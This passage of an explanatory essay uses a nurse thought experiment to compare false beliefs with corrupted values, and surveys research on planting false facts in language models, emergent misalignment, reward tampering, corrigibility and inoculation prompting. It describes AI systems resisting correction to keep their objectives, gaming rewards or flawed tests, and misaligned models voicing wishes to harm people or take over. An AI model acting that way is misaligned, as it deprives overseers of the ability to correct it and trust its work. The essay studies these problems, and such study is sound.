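Here E can be any event, including a fact about the series as a whole, so the condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose the drug had left the nurse certain that B cures between 70% and 90% of patients. She would give a probability above zero to every possible record of her first ten patients, or her first thousand. But she would give zero probability to a long-run cure rate of 40%, the rate she will actually see. Her estimate would sink to 70% and stay there, however many patients she treated.

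The theorem doesn't limit how long correction can take, and it covers only predictions about what the learner will actually observe. A false belief can last for either reason.

### How a false belief escapes correction

The nurse's patients corrected her because she read their results properly. A nurse who was completely certain of the worse medicine had to stop trusting the journal that contradicted her, but a false belief can spoil the evidence without certainty. Suppose the drug leaves the nurse's credence in B at 0.9 and also convinces her that half her patients never take what she prescribes. She now expects the better medicine to cure 40% of them and the worse one 20%. Four recoveries in ten are just what she would expect if B were the better medicine:

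1/9 × (1/2)⁴ × (4/3)⁶ ≈ 0.04

Her credence in B rises from 0.9 to about 0.96, and more patients like these will raise it further. To correct the mistake, she would need a different kind of evidence, such as a count of the tablets her patients have left.

A false belief can also keep the agent away from the evidence that would correct it. Suppose the drug leaves the nurse with the correct opinion that B cures 40%, but gives her a credence of 0.9 that A cures only 20% and 0.1 that it cures 80%, which is the truth. She gives everyone B, and four in ten recover, as she expected. Her predictions about her patients are already as good as the theorem could make them. *Map Errors*, a forum essay, considers this kind of mistake the most dangerous. People usually correct a map when they find a cliff where it shows a path, but they can walk a long way into a swamp if nothing on the way plainly contradicts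 the map.

She could find out by trying A on five patients. By her own estimate A cures 26% on average, so the trial would cost her

5 × (0.40 − 0.26) = 0.7 cures

If A cures 80%, there is about a 74% chance that at least four of the five will recover, which would persuade her to give A to the other 95. Allowing for the small chance that a bad medicine passes by luck, she can expect the trial to gain about 2.7 cures, so she should run it. But if the drug had left her with a credence of 0.99 that A cures only 20%, she would expect the trial to lose about 1 cure and gain about 0.15, so it would be sensible for her never to try A. *Map Errors* recommends asking people one trusts before doing something unusual, and making sure that a bold plan turns out tolerably if the ordinary view is right. The nurse could consult a colleague who prescribes A without giving up any cures.

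The evidence may also come too late. The nurse saved 36 cures because she saw the results of her first ten patients before she treated the other ninety. If it took a month to tell who had recovered, and an outbreak brought all 100 patients to the clinic in a week, she would lose all 40 cures, as many as with the second drug, though she would have corrected her belief by the next outbreak.

### Who could repair changed values

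The nurse who took the second drug will not look for an antidote, but her employer might. The employer could also protect her patients by forbidding commissions or paying her for each recovery, but neither would repair her values. She would go back to B as soon as the supplier found another way to pay her.

Suppose the clinic put the antidote in her tea instead. This would repair her values if somebody remembered what they used to be and she did not expect it. Her accurate beliefs make this harder, because they help her predict what the clinic will try. The misinformed nurse is much easier to help, since she and the people correcting her want the same thing.

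Reflection might restore the old values if knowing a moral truth moves people to act on it, but this has the difficulties already described. Old values that survive might also lead the agent to remove the new one, but this does not happen in an agent that simply adds up what it wants. Take the weaker version of the second drug, after which the nurse wanted commission as well as cures, so that a patient on B was worth 9 to her and a patient on A was worth 8. The antidote would remove her desire for commission and she would go back to A, so by her present values she would get 8 per patient instead of 9. She should refuse it even though she still cares about her patients, because those totals already include that concern in full.

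Real people's motives are less consistent than this. A nurse might prescribe B all day, then feel ashamed in the evening and take the antidote. She might also wish not to be someone who takes bribes, and that wish counts against the desire itself as well as the prescriptions it leads to.

### Evidence from people

Psychologists have planted false beliefs in harmless stories to study how those beliefs survive correction. In an experiment that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned cans of paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said that the cupboard had been empty. Most readers remembered the correction, yet many still brought up the paint when explaining the fire. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. The correction worked better when it offered another cause,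 such as arson. The effect suggests that people drop a false belief more slowly than the nurse did in the calculation, even when they have no stake in it.

There is less evidence about repairing values, partly because researchers cannot remove someone's concern for others and see whether it returns. Surveys that follow the same adults over several years generally find that those who cared more than most about security or achievement, for example, still do. Upheavals can shift values, however. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues followed ethnic Finns who moved from Russia to Finland, and reported in 2013 that some of the changes they had seen soon after the move had begun to reverse two years later. This gives some hope that values recover, although the migrants' values had not been corrupted. The general stability of values is little comfort to the nurse's patients, because it may make bad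 values as hard to lose as good ones.

### Planting false facts in language models

Experimenters can do something closer to the nurse's drugs with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. After the main training, developers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This can change both what the model treats as true and how it behaves.

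In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) used this method to plant false facts in language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They started by describing a world in which the false fact was true, such as one where cooks bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model expanded the description into about 40,000 articles, textbook pages and other documents, and the researchers fine-tuned Haiku on these as if they were ordinary training text. They say a model believes a fact if it acts as though the fact were true in a wide range of situations, and they leave open whether models have beliefs in any fuller sense.

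Haiku adopted most of the false facts it was trained on, but not the most absurd ones. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, it used that law to solve a physics problem. But when the researchers described both that law and the real inverse square law and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the real one. So a model can act on a false claim and still reject it when asked to compare it with the truth, which makes it hard to tell when a planted belief is gone.

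The follow-up study *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such beliefs stand up to challenge. It used fine-tuning to plant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. For comparison, it also put each fact, worded as convincingly as possible, in the unaltered model's instructions. Both methods led the model to use the facts in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. A second model then argued against each fact for four turns and pointed out the contradictions it caused. The unaltered model often abandoned the fact, while the fine-tuned versions mostly kept it and often tried to persuade the second model. They were less firm about facts that contradict basic science.

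Slocum and colleagues planted six of the false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and prompted it to think critically about the reliability of its knowledge. Its answers hardly changed as its reasoning grew to about 1,200 tokens (words or fragments of words), beyond which the reasoning only repeated itself. In one case, the reasoning mentioned that 350°F is the common advice for cakes, but the model still answered 450°F. It rarely reversed a position it had reached early in its reasoning.

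These results weaken one part of the asymmetry argument. The models had no apparent motive to keep their false beliefs about cakes, yet argument and reflection did not correct them. The nurse, however, corrected her belief after seeing six patients in ten fail to recover, not by thinking harder. A model in a debate has no comparable evidence, such as a burnt cake. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic suggest that a model working as an agent, with regular access to outside information, might gradually correct its planted beliefs, but they did not test this thoroughly. The correction might not last, because ordinary use does not usually change the model itself, and what it learns in one conversation is lost in the next unless someone stores it.

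Planted facts can also disturb unrelated beliefs. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a LessWrong post, reports that a model with 3 billion parameters also changed its position on control statements, which the training should not have affected. A model with 8 billion parameters was more stable on these statements. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that fine-tuning a model on a single false fact damaged its ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as a nonexistent river.

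Sutradhar and Roger also tried a gentler method. They fine-tuned one small model on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, placing each fact in the instructions before its document so that the model would learn to act on whatever fact the instructions contained. On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that used the fact without citing the instructions rose from 9% to 86%. This model could still mostly tell what is real, but it abandoned the false fact more easily when a user challenged it. In this comparison, the method that planted a belief more firmly also did more damage elsewhere, so a developer who removed the false fact might still have other errors to find.

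Researchers can look for traces of a planted fact inside a model with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary probes mostly classified the planted falsehoods as true. They then planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model and trained stricter probes to separate truth from falsehood. These flagged most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's training data ended. Slocum and colleagues warn that a probe may be detecting a quirk of the artificial documents used to plant the facts, which contain more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, so the model may believe a fact that a probe flags as false.

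### Emergent misalignment and its reversal

The closest experimental counterpart to the second drug is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers to programming requests, where the answers contained hidden security flaws. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes said it wanted to harm people or take over the world. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that it did so about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected afterwards as interesting, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had registered beforehand.

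*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. Because the educational examples also contained flaws, the effect looks more like a change of aims than a loss of skill. It seems to depend on whether the flaws look like an attempt to harm the user.

Schreiber and Goldstein trained models to write insecure code and reproduced the broader misalignment in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. The models usually learned to write insecure code before they changed in other ways. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided the broader misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. By contrast, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found misalignment in every model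 and subject it tested, at rates from about 17% to 35%. Different training data may explain part of the disagreement, since bad advice about health or money tends to have a stronger effect than bad code.

Where values do change, reversing the change can take surprisingly little training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples, the malicious answers had almost disappeared. A similar amount of sound health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, however, some kinds of bad behaviour had not quite returned to their original level even after further training. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure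 code than the one retrained on secure code, even though it now rarely gave malicious answers.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason to distrust such quick recoveries. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again after it had recovered. The model had apparently been responding partly to the length of the answers rather than their content.

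A cure can also pass the usual tests and still be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined models that developers had retrained on helpful, honest and harmless examples. The models behaved well under ordinary questions but still gave broadly malicious answers when the context resembled the original bad training data. Similarly, an antidote might restore the nurse's concern for patients except when a supplier's representative was in the room.

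Choosing the right retraining may not be simple either. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), retraining three versions of Qwen2.5-32B on one narrow skill reduced misalignment in the two whose bad training had weakened that skill, but not in the third, whose bad training had improved it. This kind of repair therefore seems to work by undoing a specific effect of the bad training, and a developer would need to know what that effect was.

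Other researchers have tried to repair models by altering their internal activity directly. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised Llama 3.3 70B's share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Pushing the model's activity towards a pattern associated with honesty raised its score on an honesty test above its level before the bad training, but between 21% and 24% of its answers were still misaligned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) replaced the output of five attention heads (components that pass information between parts of a text) with the output of the same heads in the original model, and misaligned answers fell substantially. The result helps to locate the damage, but the method needs a copy of the original model, which could simply be used instead, and people who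 have changed have no such copy.

### Whether these are changes of value

The training may be easy to reverse because it never removed the models' earlier aims. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that responds most strongly to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that a model learns many characters from its training text, and that examples of bad code or bad advice strengthen a malicious one. On this account, the earlier, helpful character is still there, and a little training can bring it back. The second drug, by contrast, leaves the nurse with no concern for recovery to bring back.

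*What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further, arguing that light training can make today's models profess either virtue or vice, and that neither shows what drives the mechanism that selects which role a model plays. This is a fair warning against inferring a model's values from its answers. It applies to good answers after retraining as much as to bad answers before it, so it also gives reason to doubt the repairs.

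Beliefs can also be hard to check. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which repeats some of Anthropic's experiments, argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that anyone can check. The same training can also change both beliefs and values. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues fine-tuned models on documents that discussed whether Anthropic's model Claude tends to exploit flaws in the way its work is scored. The documents contained no demonstrations of this behavior, but training on them could make models exploit such flaws more or less often. The training may have changed what the models treated as true about Claude, what they aimed at, or both.

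### A comparison nobody has made

The experiments appear to show the opposite of what the asymmetry argument claims, because planted beliefs survived four rounds of debate while malicious behaviour almost vanished after training on 120 examples. But the researchers mostly challenged the planted beliefs with arguments and extra thinking time, whereas they gave the malicious models more training. Training on a hundred true documents about cakes might remove a belief that survived debate, and debate might not change how a malicious model behaves.

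No published study seems to have planted a false belief and a changed aim in the same model and compared how easily each could be undone. The closest is *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, which trained models on liberal or conservative conversations in one experiment and on planted facts in another. The political training had less effect on questions further from its subject, though it still influenced a separate task about gender bias. The study measures how far each kind of change spreads, which is only part of what makes damage hard to repair.

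A fair test would start with two copies of one model, give one a false belief and the other a changed aim, and adjust the damage until both did equally badly at the same task. Both copies would then receive the same evidence, arguments and amount of retraining. To be relevant to the nurse's choice, the test would also have to give the copies some control over their own repair, for instance by letting them choose which examples to train on next. In the experiments so far, researchers chose the examples and the models could not refuse them. If the asymmetry argument is right, the misinformed copy should pick examples that correct its belief, and the copy with the changed aim should avoid examples that it can tell would restore its original aim.

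## Designing AI systems that learn without changing their objectives

A model that avoided training examples because they would restore its original objective would be a serious problem for its developers. They want an AI system to keep learning about the world without its objective changing. But if they gave it a bad objective, they need to be able to replace it.

A fixed objective is easy to get wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by scoring points. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, so it scored highly but lost every race. The alternative is to let the system learn its objective from people while it works. People can then correct mistakes, but the system's actions also affect what people tell it, so it has a reason to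 seek whichever answer would be easiest to satisfy.

### Why a system may resist correction

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a robot on a small grid. The robot can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its reward function sets how much each is worth. The designers want a reward of 1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock, but accidentally started the robot with these values swapped. If the robot passes the square where the user stands, the user will correct the values.

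The grid holds two rocks and one diamond. If we count only what ends up in the goal area, the robot can expect to score 2 by avoiding the user and collecting the rocks. If it passes the user, it will later collect the diamond instead, which is worth −1 under its present reward function. A robot that foresees this will avoid the user.

A corrigible system lets its developers correct or replace its objectives. In the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Nate Soares and colleagues also wanted such a system not to manipulate or deceive its programmers, to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and to make sure that people could still correct any successors it built.

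Rewarding the robot for accepting correction doesn't achieve this. If the bonus for passing the user is less than 3, the difference between 2 and −1, the robot still walks around the user. If it is more than 3, the robot gains from every correction and may provoke some that nobody would otherwise have made. At exactly 3 the robot has no preference, like the agent in Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection*, so it has no reason to keep the path to the user clear either.

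### Planning by the present reward function

The robot might also raise its reward without doing its job. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information it receives. In one version of the grid, the robot can step on squares that reverse the value of a rock or a diamond. In another, it can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, a modest version of Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

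Reversing the values pays off for an ordinary reinforcement learner, because it maximises

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ is the state of the world at step t and Θₜ is whatever reward function the robot has by then. It makes rocks and diamonds both worth 1 and collects everything. In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an agent should instead judge every future step by the reward function it has now, at step k:

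Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Switching to a more generous function later would no longer improve the robot's score. But what the robot does about the user depends on what it assumes about its own later actions.

| How the robot scores the future | What it assumes about its later moves | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| By whatever function it has at the time | They will follow whatever function it has then | Makes both objects worth 1 and collects both |
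| By its present function | They will follow whatever function it has then | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its present function | They will follow its present function | Takes its usual route past the user and ends up collecting diamonds |

The robot that avoids the user reasons like the realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' earlier work on self-modification, and the robot that accepts correction reasons like the ignorant agent. An agent that ignores how a correction would change its behaviour has no motive to prevent the correction, although such ignorance looked like a defect in the earlier work. Everitt and colleagues conclude that designers have to decide whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting users change it.

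Because it plans on a false assumption, the robot may spend an hour pushing rocks into the goal area and, once corrected, another hour pushing them out. It also has no reason to look for the user, so it falls short of what Soares and colleagues wanted. And the result holds only if the reward function affects the world solely through the robot's actions. If others could read the function, the robot might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate, much as Omohundro's agent might adopt a taste for revenge.

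To prevent the trick with the camera lens, Everitt and colleagues recommend Hibbard's idea of applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. This creates a new problem, because learning can change how the agent represents those beliefs. Suppose the robot represents 90% confidence that it has delivered a diamond as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward is still based on the first number, it will now encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed.

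A robot that foresees this has a reason to stop updating its model of the world. It would be sacrificing the accuracy of its beliefs to protect its values, much like an agent that avoids physics for fear of de Blanc's ontological crisis. It could keep both by updating the reward function to match the new way of representing beliefs. A robot that plans as if it will always use its present model has no reason to block the update. In both cases, someone still has to make sure the reward function interprets the robot's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the robot may find a belief that the function wrongly counts as success.

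### Learning the objective from people

The corrected robot has the right objective only because a user happened to be standing in the right place. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), the agent has to find out its objective for itself. The paper gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The child can easily earn a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker", but can earn only 1 if it is "doctor".

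To adapt the example slightly, suppose that the two careers are equally likely to be right for the child. The father knows which one is right, while the mother says "banker" to everyone.

Ask the father: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

Ask the mother: 10

A child who simply maximises expected reward asks the mother. The child has chosen an objective while appearing to learn one. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. To be unriggable, it must meet the condition that

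Σ P(h | π) × e(h) is the same for every policy π

where h is a possible history of actions and answers, P(h | π) is its probability if the agent follows policy π, and e(h) is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by how likely each is after h. In the example, the child should expect an even mixture of banker and doctor whoever it plans to ask. Conditionalization puts the same limit on credences.

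This condition still allows some manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program gets a reward of 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it can press a key that makes it get the reward if the other side wins instead. Either way, there is a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a white win, so the process counts as unriggable. But the program will press the key because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

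Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard. In an uninfluenceable process, facts about the world determine the right reward function, and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. An instruction to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago meets this standard. If someone will write the reward an hour from now, the instruction fails because the agent can write its own. The designer can fix this by asking for the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still write a message, but that message would not be evidence about the right objective.

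One experiment compared the two kinds of learner on a small grid with a parent on either side and two squares representing careers, one containing money and the other a stethoscope. Each step reduced the score by 0.1. The ordinary learner gave the two careers equal weight until it reached a parent, then adopted whatever objective that parent gave it. The other learner used the envelope method, and its objective was whatever the mother would have said if it had gone straight to her. The scores here are calculated with the mother's answer as the correct objective.

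| What the parents will say | What the ordinary learner does | Its true score | Score with the envelope method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother says "banker" and the father "doctor" | Walks to the mother to hear an answer it could predict | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each may say either, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

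When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learner avoids asking. It can predict the answer, but the answer changes its objective only once it hears it. By not asking, it keeps an objective that gives half weight to the money, and it scores 4.9 by that objective.

The envelope method requires designers to define many things in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues admit that a learning process that people can modify while the system runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for corrigibility because the most important corrections may be ones nobody foresaw. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the system learns its objective by an uninfluenceable process but plans as if that process will never change, so it has no reason to stop people from changing the process. Even so, a system that has an incentive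 to learn its users' preferences might question them more forcefully than they would like.

### When the reward data are wrong

A system can also learn the wrong objective without steering anybody. Everitt and colleagues imagine a household robot that stands in the shower and short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward of 1. They give every state of the world a true reward and an observed one, and measure how much less true reward the robot gets than one that knew everything from the start.

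If any state's reward could be wrong in any way, the robot cannot learn what to do. Baking cakes might be good and the shower worthless, or the other way round, and both possibilities fit everything it observes. Everitt and colleagues prove that no way of choosing can then reduce the worst-case loss below half the greatest possible loss.

The robot's problem remains even if it assumes that only a few states are corrupt, or treats the reward as evidence about the true objective instead of as the thing to maximise. It still needs a way to find out which states are corrupt. If it learns about each state only by being there, it never gets evidence that the shower's reward is corrupt, and in the worst case it misses almost all of the true reward. Like the nurse whose drug also convinced her that half her patients skip their tablets, the robot can reason perfectly well and still be wrong.

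The solution is to let the robot learn about the shower from somewhere else. Suppose it can judge both the kitchen and the shower from either room, and it knows that at most one room distorts its judgement. From both rooms, the kitchen appears to be worth 1 and the shower 0. These values must be correct, because they could be wrong only if both rooms distorted its judgement. In general, if at most q places are corrupt, the robot can trust the majority judgement from more than 2q places. With three corrupt places, seven are enough, because at least four will be accurate. One place is enough if the designers have made sure that it is safe, as they might in their own laboratory.

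Ordinary rewards can't meet these conditions, because each gives the robot information only about its current state. Watching an expert helps somewhat, but mostly reveals the value of nearby states. Stories can describe any situation, and the robot can hear them almost anywhere. People can also evaluate situations carefully after the robot has returned to the laboratory. Everitt and colleagues consider stories and these later evaluations the most promising sources and recommend combining several. But the guarantee covers faults in the robot's senses, not prejudices the storytellers share. The robot would hear the same prejudice everywhere, so comparing stories wouldn't reveal it.

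Where such data are unavailable, a robot can limit the damage by quantilising, which means picking at random among the options whose observed reward is above some threshold instead of seeking the highest. If good options are plentiful and 0.1% of states are corrupt, a quantilising agent's average loss per step is at most about 0.06 out of 1. In a small experiment, one square displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, while several others were worth 0.9. A standard learner averaged an observed reward of 0.924 and a true reward of 0.009. A quantilising agent averaged 0.915 observed and 0.765 true, though its true reward varied widely between runs.

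### True information that changes an objective

Good data may also change what a system aims at. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines this possibility through a family of philosophical arguments about the origins of human values. Suppose someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that she once took a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief may still be true, but she has lost her reason for holding it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values: natural selection shaped some or all of our values and does not track moral truth, so we have no good reason to hold those values.

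These arguments are very controversial, but they don't have to be sound to affect an AI system. Dale and Saad suggest that if one of them undermines a system's aims, the system is probably vulnerable to other arguments too. A developer might therefore try to protect the system's values by restricting its beliefs, keeping it ignorant of these arguments.

Dale and Saad expect this to fail. The premises are scattered throughout the models' training data, and removing general principles of reasoning would damage the system's thinking on other subjects. A capable system with internet access would probably come across the arguments anyway. It might even notice the gap in its knowledge and infer that someone hid the arguments because they gave it grounds to change its values.

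Training the system on the arguments has its own dangers. A system that learns to drop a prejudice against animals because the prejudice comes from tribal instincts might also drop the belief that friends and family matter, which may have a similar origin. It could seek out arguments that would make its values easier to satisfy. It could also reject the values its developers chose for it, on the grounds that people often shape the values of others for reasons unrelated to truth.

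Dale and Saad conclude that a system should err towards changing its values too little. Responding wrongly to a debunking argument could make a safe system dangerous, and responding correctly won't fix a system that is already dangerous. If overseers can still correct the system, they can fix too much caution later. This is a good argument for keeping values stable, but it depends on corrigibility, and many values give a system reason to resist correction.

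Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. They suggest testing it with invented evidence that people's belief that early death is bad has evolutionary causes unconnected with moral truth. The members then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. If the rules require unanimity, a single vote against prevents the killing. The idea relies on the members making different mistakes, which may be too much to expect of several copies of one model with different instructions. It also relies on inaction being safe, and Dale and Saad acknowledge that in motorway driving it often isn't.

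A system might also change its values without meeting such an argument, by simplifying them. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how an agent may come to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Some people, for example, start with ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians who care mainly about total welfare. An AI system that values curiosity, access to more tools and stockpiling resources might merge them into a desire for power over the world. Another might combine obedience and human morality into a desire to do what people would want under ideal conditions, which could be an improvement.

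Scientists simplify their beliefs in much the same way, as when they came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. But they could check the new theory against observations, whereas an agent that simplifies its values can check the result only against the values it started with. Ngo calls the tendency to keep those values conservatism, and thinks that early advanced AI systems may have more of it than people do, because large networks have less need to economise. But he thinks that if a system did simplify its values, the change would be hard to predict or detect, and might happen only when the system meets an unfamiliar situation. He offers this as a way of thinking about AI values and presents no experiments.

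The same problem arises when AI systems inform people. In *Oracle AI*, a short forum post, Stuart Armstrong considers an AI adviser that answers a single question. An adviser rewarded only for strict accuracy might describe the position of every atom, which would help nobody, while one rewarded for people's reactions might learn to manipulate them. Armstrong suggests that the adviser should make people's beliefs about the question as accurate as possible while changing their values little or not at all. He adds that beliefs are probably hard to tell from values, given how useful this approach would be.

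Armstrong's later work with Mindermann supports that suspicion, because it shows that behaviour alone is not enough to separate what people want from how they choose. One reader of the post asked how such an adviser would avoid repeating its programmers' ideology, and others doubted that human values are stable. Armstrong replied that human values have varied little compared with all the values an agent could have.

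Limiting value change also causes a problem because true answers sometimes ought to change people's values. If a cruel man would become kind by reading his victims' letters, this adviser would have to keep the letters from him or describe them in a way that left him unmoved. The limit is more useful for questions about medicines or bridges, where an answer that changed the listener's values would suggest that something had gone wrong.

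### Goals and beliefs over long conversations

Language models can depart from their instructions without further training. In a technical report from May 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues gave models a goal at the start of a task and then pressured them to pursue competing goals. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its original goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. But every model drifted to some degree, and drift correlated with a growing tendency to copy patterns from earlier in the text.

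Stated beliefs shift too. In November 2025, Jiayi Geng and colleagues reported that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety questions. Grok 4's stated beliefs on political issues shifted by 27.2% after it read texts arguing for the opposing position. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures are better evidence that drift occurs than of how large it is now.

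An agent that copies its own earlier moves may not have acquired a new goal, and a model that agrees with the last thing it read may only be following the conversation. A developer can usually undo this kind of drift by starting a new conversation, because the model itself hasn't changed, but changes from training last longer.

### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes developers cannot avoid training a model on examples of bad behaviour, such as code that exploits a flaw in the tests instead of solving the problem. They want the model to learn what is useful in the examples without becoming malicious in general. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) achieves this by adding an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then removing that instruction when people use the model.

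In the simplest experiment, a model trained on correct answers to maths problems, all in Spanish and in capital letters, picked up both habits. But when an instruction during training described the model as always speaking Spanish, it later answered in English and often still used capitals. The same method reduced emergent misalignment. When the instruction described the model as a malicious, evil assistant, the model still learned to write insecure code but showed far less malice elsewhere.

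Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the examples less surprising. If the instruction already explains why the answers are in Spanish, fitting the examples during training requires less change to the model's general habits.

The method resembles the kidnapped man's self-deception about the puppy in that the learner's account of what is happening affects which of its tendencies the reward strengthens. But the man needed a false belief that shut out his real situation, whereas an inoculation prompt can be true. In an experiment with hidden triggers that made a model misbehave, prompts worked better the more accurately they described the trigger. A developer can also actually permit a behavior, for instance by telling the model that it may exploit flawed tests in this task.

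The prompt doesn't have to be accurate either. Describing an evil assistant also reduced misalignment in a model trained on harmless but eccentric tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The prompt seems to work when it leads the model to expect the behaviour it is about to learn. So there is usually no need to deceive the model, and an honest prompt may work just as well.

According to *Conditional misalignment*, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models, and MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that it substantially reduced emergent misalignment there. But the bad behaviour may remain and reappear when something in the prompt triggers it. In one test, GPT-4.1 was trained on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, it gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies to questions in the format of the training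 examples. Inoculation mostly stopped this, but restoring the training prompt raised the figure to nearly 100%. Some of the models also gave their name as Hitler when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

How developers produce the examples affects how often misaligned answers appear. In another test, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions. When the training answers came from a different model, restoring the training prompt led to misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, the rate was 11.6%, and similar or opposite prompts no longer had any effect. Including written reasoning in the examples also helped. Anthropic's training probably has both features, so its models may be less affected, but neither feature eliminated the problem in these tests.

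### Whether developers should give models false beliefs

Developers could also deceive a model for safety. Researchers at Anthropic planted false facts in Claude 3.5 Haiku with such uses in mind. A developer might replace dangerous knowledge with plausible errors, or plant a belief in a fictitious security hole and see whether a misaligned model tries to use it.

Comparing losses, as the nurse did, supports some of this, because a false belief about how to make a nerve agent will hardly ever affect a decision the model ought to make. The case for staged tests is even stronger. Nobody can responsibly give a model control of a real power station to see what it would do, and a model that knows it is being tested may behave well only for that reason.

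However, Sutradhar and Roger's experiments showed that planted falsehoods don't always stay where developers put them. Dale and Saad's warning about hidden arguments also applies to planted falsehoods, because a model that discovers one lie has a reason to doubt everything else its developer has told it. Correction may also depend on trust. A model that has been given false assurances will have less reason to believe its developer when told, truthfully, that it can object to a change without having to resist it.

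There may also be a duty to the system itself. Dale and Saad mention but do not pursue the idea that AI systems with moral status might have a claim to some say in their own values. A system with false beliefs about its situation would have difficulty using that say well.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic writes that it cares about being honest with the model but has to balance this against other considerations, such as testing the model in artificial scenarios that would be dangerous or infeasible to run for real. It says it hopes to find ways to help Claude trust it when it counts. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI, so it has a practical reason to earn that trust.

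This position allows staged tests, but a permanent false belief is harder to defend. A developer can acknowledge a test once it ends, whereas a planted belief about nerve agents has to last as long as the model is in use, and the developer can't admit to it without weakening it. If the aim is only to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, developers can leave it out of the training data. The model would then have a gap in its knowledge instead of an error, like the nurse who has forgotten which medicine is better, and its developers could tell it that the gap is there and why.
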